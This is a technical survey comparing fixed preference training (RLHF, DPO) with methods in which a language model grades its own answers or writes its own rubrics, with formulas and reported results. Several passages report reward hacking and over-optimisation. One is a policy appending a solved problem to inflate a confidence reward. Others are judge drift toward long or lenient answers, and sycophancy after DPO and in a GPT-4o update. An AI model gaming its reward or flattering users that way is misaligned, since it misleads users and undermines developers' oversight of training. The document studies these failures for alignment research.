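# Alignment methods in which a model adjusts its own training signal, compared with fixed preference training

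## Fixed preference training, and the parts of it a model can take over

Preference training comes after developers have trained a language model to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers to instructions. It adds information about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the original form, people compare the answers, and their judgments stay fixed while the model learns from them. In a newer family of methods, the model supplies part of the judgment, for instance by grading its own answers (self-rewarding training), so the training signal changes as the model does. It is an open question whether a changing signal produces better models than a fixed one or mostly amplifies the mistakes a model already makes.

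The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. A *reward model* is a separate model trained on preference pairs to score any answer.

### The objective and its optimum

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its three usual phases. First, developers fine-tune a model on good examples. Next, they sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

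Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer an answer with score r1 to an answer with score r2 with probability σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

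A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones it learned from, which makes the raw score a risky target. RLHF therefore subtracts a *KL penalty*, a charge for differing from the *reference model*, which is a frozen earlier copy of the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the policy, the objective is:

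```
maximise   E[ r(x, y) ]  −  beta × KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

Beta sets the strength of the penalty. A second reason for the penalty, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that it keeps the answers varied. Without it, maximising the score would favour putting all the probability on a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

```
π*(y | x)  =  π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x)
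```

The optimal policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over beta, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the rescaling constant. This is the optimum because, if we write the KL term inside the average and divide by minus beta, maximising the objective becomes minimising the average of log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/beta))]. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a probability distribution and adds only a constant that the policy cannot affect. Apart from that constant, the average is now the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, which reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two are identical.

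Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers, whose rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 0.73 when beta is 1 and 0.99995 when beta is 0.1. A small beta therefore turns a modest difference in reward into near-certainty, and if the reward favors the wrong answer, the policy will choose that answer almost every time.

### How DPO follows

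Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

```
r(x, y)  =  beta × log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]  +  beta × log Z(x)
```

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and what is left is the probability of a human choice written purely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Put the policy under training in place of π*, take minus the log of the probability of the label that people actually gave, and the result is the DPO loss:

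```
loss  =  −log σ( beta × log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ]
               − beta × log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )
```

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other. The policy's *implicit reward* for an answer is beta × log(π/π_ref). Because of the cancelled term, implicit rewards can be compared between answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts.

Standard RLHF must hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). DPO needs only two, and it generates no text during training.

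### One pair, worked through

Suppose beta is 0.1 and, for some prompt, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The policy is then about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the other. The implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.2, the modelled probability of the human choice is σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the loss is −log 0.55 = 0.60. A training step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

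Flipping the label while leaving everything else unchanged makes the margin −0.2, the modelled preference 0.45 and the loss 0.80. The training step then pushes in the opposite direction and slightly harder, because the DPO gradient weights each pair by how strongly the implicit reward contradicts its label. That weight is 0.45 for the original label and 0.55 for the flipped one. The gap widens as training goes on, and at a margin of 2 the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate, but the weighting also gives a wrong label more force than a right one when the policy already orders the pair correctly.

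Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 also give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60, although the policy has made both answers less likely. The probability they lose has to go to answers that nobody labelled. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a 2026 course on post-training, shows a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin kept widening while the preferred answer's probability could still drift down.

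The true reward is unknown, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, and the labels are the only information about it that enters training, so DPO is only as good as its labels. The experiments in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) rely on this. The runs that induce a behaviour and those that reduce it use the same DPO recipe on Llama-3.1-8B (beta 0.1, a frozen reference model, 755,920 pairs) but different pairs.

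### DPO since 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Adoption took a few months, partly because the method needed surprisingly low learning rates. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment. DPO is the natural fixed baseline for any method that changes its own training signal, since everything in it is set before the first training step.

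DPO's role has narrowed since. In Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, controlled comparisons put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, and the leading suspected cause is that it trains on answers from earlier or different models. In his lecture, he describes DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. Recent open models mostly use it as one of several training stages. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) place it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Run naively, DPO made their model less accurate, though the same recipe caused no such loss in a dense model. The cause seems to have been the mechanism that spreads work across the model's specialised sub-networks, because the problem went away when they switched that mechanism off for the DPO stage.

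Preference labels also come from humans less often now. According to Lambert, most DPO uses labels from a strong model. Some DPO uses no judge at all. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds pairs by "delta learning", in which a strong model writes the preferred answer and a much weaker one writes the rejected answer, so the label only records which model wrote each answer. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both used Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters for this.

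Inexpensive preference labels can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after its DPO stage. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. The training signal stayed fixed throughout both runs. Because a fixed signal can be wrong from the start, a similar fault in a model trained with a self-adjusting method is not necessarily caused by the adjustment.

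### What a run can hold fixed

A training run has at least eight parts that developers can either fix or allow to change: the prompts, the answers, the labels, the judge that produces the labels, the criteria the judge applies, the form of the loss, beta, and the reference model. In a *fixed preference method*, the labels or reward model, the criteria and the loss do not change with the policy. In a *self-adjusting method*, the policy, or a model trained alongside it, changes at least one of the labels, criteria, loss or reward during optimisation.

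Iterative DPO is a borderline case of fixed preference training. It repeats DPO on fresh answers from the current policy, which a judge then labels. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes a version that does this continuously. For each example, the current policy writes two answers, and a separately trained reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. Those probabilities replace the hard labels in the loss, except that an answer stuck in an infinite loop automatically loses. The report found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on pre-collected answers. The method still counts as fixed if the judge stays frozen, because the new answers are judged by the same standard.

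| Part of the run | Human-labelled DPO | RLHF with a frozen reward model | Iterative DPO with a frozen judge | Self-adjusting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Fixed | Fixed | Usually fixed | Fixed, or partly model-written |
| Answers | Fixed | New, from the policy | New, from the policy | Usually new, from the policy |
| Labels or scores | Fixed | New, from a fixed scorer | New, from a fixed judge | New, often from a changing judge |
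| Judge | People, before training | Frozen | Frozen | Often the policy or a model trained with it |
| Criteria | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in some, rewritten in others |
| Form of the loss | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Usually fixed, altered in some |
| Beta | Fixed | Fixed, or adjusted by a preset rule | Usually fixed | Usually fixed, adjusted in some |
| Reference model | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen within a round, sometimes replaced between rounds | Varies |

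A change in either of the last two rows does not by itself make a method self-adjusting. Some RLHF runs automatically raise or lower beta to keep the KL divergence near a target, using a rule that people chose in advance. Others drop the penalty. Liu and colleagues removed both the KL term and the reference model from Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning on instruction-following, where programs check whether an answer meets the stated constraints. Those programs are an *external anchor*, a part of the signal that the policy cannot change. Human labels, a frozen judge and fixed criteria are also external anchors.

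The last column describes a more limited role than "a model tunes its own objective" suggests. People usually write the whole procedure (the grading prompt, the scale, the rule that turns grades into pairs, the loss, and the number of rounds) and leave one part for the model's output to fill. A model that grades its own answers from 0 to 5 has a large influence on what it becomes, but people decided that it would be graded and that a 5 should beat a 3. Which part is left open and which external anchors remain around it are more informative than the method's name.

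### Two hopes, two worries, and how each would show

One hope is that the judge improves along with the policy. A frozen reward model learns only from its original training pairs, so it may be unable to distinguish between answers from a policy that has since changed. If learning to answer better also makes a model better at grading, the training signal could keep pace with the policy. The judge's agreement with held-out human labels would then rise from round to round, and a policy trained with the updated judge would beat one trained with the original judge, given equally fresh answers and the same number of training steps.

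The other hope is that self-adjustment will need fewer human labels. The evidence for this would be equal quality from fewer labels, on tests that people or programs score. Fixed methods would be hard to improve on here, because many already use a strong model's verdicts or no judge at all. Self-adjustment could remove the need for a stronger model, which matters most to developers whose policy is already the strongest model they have.

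The opposing worry is *drift*, a change during training in what the signal rewards that has no basis in an outside standard. For example, a judge might come to favour longer or more confident answers. Developers can detect drift by keeping a set of old answer pairs with human labels and having each round's judge grade them again. Since the answers have not changed, any change in the verdicts comes from the judge. The judge has improved if its new verdicts agree more often with the human labels, and has drifted if they change without agreeing more. A judge that becomes equally more generous to every answer does no harm in pairwise training, because the added constant cancels when two scores are compared.

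The second worry is that the policy overfits to its own judgements, which is a case of *over-optimisation*: training keeps raising the *proxy reward*, the score being optimised, while the *true reward*, the quality that score is meant to measure, stalls or falls. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Testing on new prompts reveals ordinary overfitting, but it does not reveal a bad proxy if the same proxy grades the answers, so an independent measure is needed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, 2023) provided one by replacing the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose score served as the true reward for any answer.

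Over-optimisation also occurs in models that do not grade themselves. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which validated almost anything a user told it. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update three days later. The faults in a frozen reward model do not change, however, so developers can look for them once. When the policy is also the judge, a training step that changes its answers can also change the faults in its grading, so a check made in the first round may no longer hold in the third.

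## Models that score their own answers

Self-scoring methods differ mainly in how they get a score from the policy. Some prompt it to write a grade. Others calculate a score from the probabilities it assigns, or from how often its sampled answers agree.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) devised the procedure that later work on prompted grades usually starts from. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations in which people also ranked alternative answers. A set of 3,200 examples taught the model to follow instructions, and a set of 1,630 taught it to grade answers. The human rankings in the grading set came without scores or justifications, so the team had a fine-tuned model generate these and kept those whose scores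 matched the human ranking.

The resulting model, M1, then went through a loop:

1. A separate frozen model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. The current policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and a script averages the grades.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If they tie, the script drops the prompt.
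5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy both writes and grades the answers in the next round.

Using the judge prompt, the model gives an answer one point for each of five criteria: being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, dealing usefully with its basic elements, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality without padding. The prompt's wording greatly affects how often the model agrees with human rankings. The model trained only on the instruction-following examples agreed on 65.1% of answer pairs with this prompt, and on 26.6% with a prompt that offered five quality levels as a multiple choice.

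Yuan and colleagues ran the loop twice. They measured the policy on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and measured the judge against human rankings held out of training.

| Model | Trained on | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length | Judge's agreement with human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Human seed data | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
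| M2 | Pairs graded by M1 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | Pairs graded by M2 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

GPT-4 preferred M3 on 62.5% of prompts and the model with only instruction-following training on 9.8%. The authors' blind ratings on 50 prompts also favoured M3. The model became a better judge over the two rounds of self-training, although neither round added any grading examples. But the human grading data had already raised its agreement with humans by 13.6 points, and the two rounds added only 3. The share of answers it gave full marks that were also the humans' favourites rose from 41.5% to 44.3% in the first round, then fell to 43.2% in the second.

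The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's and judges tend to favour longer answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. All the comparisons are with earlier rounds or supervised fine-tuning, and none keeps M1 as the judge throughout. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from updating the judge and how much from extra training on new answers.

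The model still depended on outside sources for the seed answers and rankings, the judge prompt and its scale, and the frozen model that wrote the prompts. Claude 2, another company's model, also compared checkpoints to determine when to stop training. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), places self-trained judges between evaluation grounded in human judgement and rewards that need no human evaluation.

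### Judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop builds preference pairs only from answers, so any improvement in grading is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgements. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the policy then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing the written judgements two at a time and choosing the more accurate one. It makes each comparison in both orders because model judges often favour whichever text comes first. The method converts the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and pairs the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated. DPO trains on these pairs and the ordinary answer pairs. Only the first two of the four rounds trained the judge this way.

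The method also tries to stop answers from growing. If S_max and S_min are the best and worst average grades for a prompt, a parameter ρ between 0 and 1 defines two tiers:

```
top tier:     from (1 − ρ) × S_max + ρ × S_min   up to S_max
bottom tier:  from S_min   up to (1 − ρ) × S_min + ρ × S_max
```

The rule takes the shortest answer in the top tier as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom tier as the rejected one. At ρ = 0, it picks the answers with the highest and lowest grades.

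Meta-Rewarding raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects statistically for answer length, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, Meta-Rewarding scored 29.1% and Self-Rewarding 27.3%, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points.

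Meta-Rewarding did only slightly better than training with an outside reward model. SPPO, an iterative method that uses a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Replacing the self-judge with a 34-billion-parameter reward model for the first round gave 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the self-judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that the outside model's bias toward longer answers may explain this difference.

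The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs with GPT-4 labels, its agreement with GPT-4 went from 56.0% to 57.4% over four rounds, a difference of two or three pairs. Its agreement with human rankings rose and then fell back. The meta-judge also became biased towards higher grades. It preferred the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Because the scale has a maximum, this leaves good answers with such similar grades that the judge can hardly tell them apart. Later variants, such as CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding, try to deal with unreliable or shrinking score differences.

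Meta-Rewarding needs nearly the same outside material as its predecessor. It reuses Yuan and colleagues' grading examples and model-written prompts. People wrote the judge and meta-judge prompts.

### Labels from the policy's own probabilities

A model trained with DPO can already score answers using its implicit reward. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced DICE, which uses this score to label new pairs without a judge prompt. DICE starts from a policy trained with one round of DPO on outside labels. The policy samples 16 answers to each prompt, the implicit reward ranks them, and the best and worst become a pair for another round of DPO. The next round's score compares the new policy with the one before it.

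An answer's implicit reward is therefore high if the previous round of DPO made that answer more likely. Ranking by it extends whatever the earlier labels taught to new answers, including any unintended lesson. One such lesson was length: the preferred answers came out 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones on average. Chen and colleagues subtracted a charge for length:

```
r_LR(x, y)  =  beta × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]  −  alpha × length(y)
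```

They used random search to find the alpha that brought the average length difference across the whole dataset closest to zero. At alpha = 0.023, the difference was −21 characters.

The other addition is *experience replay*, which mixes pairs from the original, outside-labelled dataset into each round. These pairs have more reliable labels than the new ones, but their answers are older and fit the current policy less well. An even mixture worked best for the Zephyr model.

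Chen and colleagues compared two rounds of DICE with two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs, and with prompting the policy to grade its answers from 0 to 5. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| After two rounds | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| DPO on original pairs, same reference model | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| DPO on original pairs, updated reference model | 4.6% | 22.5% |
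| Policy prompted as judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Unlike both DPO baselines, DICE has the advantage of fresh answers. The prompted judge also worked on fresh answers, so comparing DICE with it looks like better evidence for the implicit reward. But in the first round, most of DICE's lead came from correcting for length. In the ablations, one round of DICE with neither the length penalty nor replay took Zephyr to only 13.3%, below the 15.4% from one round with the prompted judge. Adding the length penalty alone raised the win rate to 18.9%, and adding replay as well raised it to 19.0%. Without replay, doubling alpha cut the win rate from 18.9% to 14.4% and shrank the answers to under half their length.

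Some separate evidence suggests that the labels are good. On 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data. However, Chen and colleagues chose beta for each method by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they then reported. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

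The only outside data are the original preference labels and the prompts, which come from the same dataset. The method uses these labels in both the first DPO stage and replay.

### The same four answers under each method

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the policy samples four answers. Answer A explains the scattering of light in detail. B gives the same explanation in two sentences. C claims, fluently and at length, that the sky reflects the sea. D says only that the air makes it blue. The numbers below are invented, with beta set to 0.1 and alpha to 0.003.

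| Answer | Length | Average grade | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Length-regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 4.67 | 26 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| B | 200 | 3.67 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 900 | 4.33 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| D | 40 | 1.67 | −4 | −0.4 | −0.52 |

Self-Rewarding pairs the answers with the highest and lowest grades, so DPO learns to prefer A to D. With ρ = 0.4, Meta-Rewarding's length rule puts answers graded 3.47 or above in the top tier and picks the shortest, which is B, so DPO learns to prefer B to D. The plain implicit reward ranks C above D, which trains the policy towards the false explanation. DICE's length-regularised reward ranks B above A.

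The detailed correct answer is the winner under Self-Rewarding and the loser under DICE. DICE's length penalty weight, alpha, balances lengths over the whole dataset, so it can still lead to the wrong choice for a particular prompt. All these methods discard every answer between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so answer C, a fluent mistake with a fairly good score, is never the rejected answer and gets no direct correction.

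### Votes and confidence

For problems with a definite answer, agreement between samples can replace a judge. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 solutions to each problem, extracted the final answers and treated the most common one as correct:

```
reward(y_i)  =  1   if answer(y_i) is the most common of answer(y_1), …, answer(y_N)
                0   otherwise
```

They trained on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four solutions end in 12, 12, 15 and 9, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two more likely even if the correct answer is 15.

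Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on each benchmark's questions without the answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct answers with training on majority votes among the model's own answers, using Qwen2.5-3B and 7,500 mathematics problems. Both methods reached 63.6% on MATH500. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, correct answers gave 82.6% and votes 82.0%. In these tests, voting removed the need for an answer key with almost no loss in accuracy.

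Voting suits mathematics and other tasks with short answers that a program can extract and match. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for a vote. EMPO, one of the methods they survey, extends voting by grouping answers with similar meanings and setting each answer's reward to its group's share of the samples.

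A hard vote also discards information, since a result of 33 to 31 produces the same label as 64 to 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection formally and adds that the majority may share a systematic error on complex problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when such labels are reliable, using votes with online DPO.

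Confidence requires no answer extraction at all. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, replaces the reward in GRPO with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the policy's predictions are from a uniform guess over its vocabulary V:

```
self-certainty(y | x)  =  average over positions t of  KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) )
                       =  − 1 / (|y| × |V|)  ×  Σ_t Σ_v log( |V| × π(v | x, y_<t) )
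```

In the formula, U is the uniform distribution, y_<t is the answer before position t, and v runs over the vocabulary. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51, and a 99–1 prediction scores 1.61. The formula uses no information about the task or the correct answer, so the method works only if confident answers tend to be good ones. Other methods use similar measures, such as the negative entropy of each prediction or the probability of the whole answer.

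Intuitor scored 61.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% achieved by training on correct answers. Neither run had trained on code, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Intuitor scored 15.3%, compared with 8.5% for training on correct answers and 9.3% for the untrained model. Self-certainty may therefore suit tasks with longer, less uniform outputs, provided the model's confidence is informative there.

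Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens if the original model keeps scoring confidence throughout. After about 100 steps, the policy had learned to append an already solved problem, which raised its score. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This exploit did not appear when the current policy did the scoring. The result supports using a changing signal, but it comes from one set-up with a small batch, and He and colleagues found that performance eventually falls after an initial rise with either votes or confidence as the signal.

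*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether average self-certainty can sustain improvement. Its method ranks the tokens within each answer by certainty, compares answers at matching ranks, and turns the comparisons into binary rewards. The voting and confidence methods still use problems from outside the model, and people choose the reward formula. Voting also requires a program to extract the answers.

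### Newer self-judges

Recent work has returned to prompting the model to judge its own answers, usually with reinforcement learning instead of rounds of DPO. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the policy compares its answers in pairs, and each answer is rewarded by its share of wins. As judge, the policy receives +1 for a verdict that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for one that contradicts it. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count.

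SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9% in a few dozen training steps. Ou and colleagues re-ran the older methods on the same model without the human seed data, so that no method had an outside training signal. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7%, and Self-Rewarding finished at 51.3%, below where it started. The seed labels may have mattered more to the original results than the name "self-rewarding" implies, although Qwen3-8B is also a much stronger starting point than Llama 2. SERL needs only prompts and a judge template. But its judge reward measures consistency, so it can reward a judge that always picks the more confident-sounding answer.

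In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as much from its own judgements as from those of models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, across four benchmarks. This suggests that small policies, at least, may be able to learn without a stronger model as judge.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between a frozen and an updated self-judge in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that physicians helped build. Each conversation has its own *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, and the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

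One run used the original Qwen3-32B as a frozen judge, while in the others the policy judged its own answers as it trained. On HealthBench's hard questions, graded by GPT-4.1, the untrained model scored 0.147, the frozen-judge run 0.446, and the self-judging runs 0.486 and 0.500. The 0.500 run sampled its gradings more randomly than the frozen-judge run did, so 0.486 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.446. The policy's agreement with physicians' gradings did not deteriorate during training.

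However, answers became less concise and less readable. Before training, the model also graded its own answers leniently, scoring them 0.288 where GPT-4.1 scored them 0.147. A self-judge has much less freedom here than in the original loop, because the policy decides only whether a criterion is met, while the rubric sets the criteria and their weights.

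## Models that rewrite the criteria or the loss

Several methods from 2026 let the model write the rubric used to grade its answers. Others change the formula that turns preference labels into a loss, or the data and settings of a training run.

### Why a fixed rubric stops separating answers

GRPO learns only from differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt asks how to store insulin. The rubric gives two points for saying that unopened insulin belongs in the fridge, two for warning against freezing it, and one for mentioning heat. An answer's score is its share of the available points. Early in training, the policy's answers vary. Later, every answer meets all three criteria, so someone adds a one-point criterion for saying how long an opened pen keeps at room temperature. The table gives invented scores for four answers sampled at each stage, with GRPO's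 standardised values in brackets.

| Answer | Early, old rubric | Later, old rubric | Later, with the new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 (+1.39) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+1) |
| B | 0.6 (+0.28) | 1.0 (0) | 0.83 (−1) |
| C | 0.4 (−0.28) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+1) |
| D | 0.0 (−1.39) | 1.0 (0) | 0.83 (−1) |

In the middle column, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rubric can also be too strict at the start of training and give every answer a uniformly low score.

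The new criterion restores the signal at full strength. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the values in the last column would be +1 and −1 whether the criterion was worth one point or ten, and even if it rewarded something pointless, such as an exclamation mark at the end. Once the old criteria no longer separate the answers, the new one alone determines the direction of the update for that prompt. A method that rewards a model for writing criteria that separate answers therefore needs some other reason to think those criteria separate good answers from bad ones.

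### EvoLM: training the rubric writer and the policy in turn

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, used one model, Qwen3-8B, in two roles with different prompts. As the rubric generator, it writes criteria for a question. As the policy, it answers the question. A much smaller frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the question, the rubric and an answer, and gives a score J between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the roles every 50 steps, using GRPO for both:

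```
reward for an answer a   =  J(q, r, a)

reward for a rubric r    =  0.7 × [ J(q, r, a+) − J(q, r, a−) ]  +  0.3 × format(r)
```

Here q is the question, a+ and a− are the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, and format(r) is 1 if the judge's software can parse the rubric and 0 otherwise. If the judge uses a valid rubric and scores a+ at 0.9 and a− at 0.6, the rubric's reward is 0.51. If the two scores are equal, the reward is 0.30.

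No person or outside model labels the pairs. In the method's "temporal contrast", a+ is an answer from the current policy and a− is one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. This assumes that the policy has improved in the meantime. If it has only become wordier, the generator is rewarded for criteria that favour wordiness, and the next policy phase trains the policy to meet them. A second way to make pairs is to have the model infer which question a good answer was addressing, then use its answer to the inferred question as a−. A third way is to use an answer written with the rubric in view as a+ and one written without it as a−.

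Li and colleagues trained every method for 500 policy steps and averaged the results over twelve benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average | HumanEval+ (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model (Skywork-RM-V2) | 59.7% | 47.9% | 28.3% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 45.5% |
| Rubrics from the original Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 73.7% | 45.9% |
| Generator trained first, then frozen | 68.3% | 80.2% | 35.1% |
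| EvoLM | 69.3% | 86.2% | 42.2% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the alternation, and the difference is one point. Much of EvoLM's lead comes from HumanEval+. The other eleven benchmarks average 67.7% for EvoLM, 67.4% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 67.2% for the generator frozen after training. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended writing, both sets of prompted rubrics did better than EvoLM, although open-ended tasks are the main reason for using rubrics.

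Small changes to the set-up also moved the average by more than a point. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered it to 66.5%. The paper describes a mixture of all three kinds of pair as its default, but in its ablations the mixture scored 67.8%, while temporal contrast alone scored the headline 69.3%. A one-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that updating the generator helps.

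On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the reward model ranked answers correctly 86.4% of the time, against 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics, yet it produced the worst policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. That may be right, but the final scores would look the same if the reward model had been a poor fit for the benchmarks used to evaluate the policy from the start of training.

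The rubrics became more concrete. The share of criteria consisting only of a short label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one geometry problem, 80% of the weight went to a criterion stating that the maximum area was 144. The small judge can check this easily because it only has to match a number. However, the generator has to solve the problem itself to write such a criterion, and if its solution were wrong, every answer to that prompt would be graded against it.

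Some evidence suggests that EvoLM's rubrics also work outside the original training run. On HealthBench, rankings based on them agreed with rankings based on experts' rubrics for 58.4% of answer pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. The same small judge applied both sets. Li and colleagues also froze the trained rubric generator and used it to train two other models, which scored about one point higher than the same models trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics.

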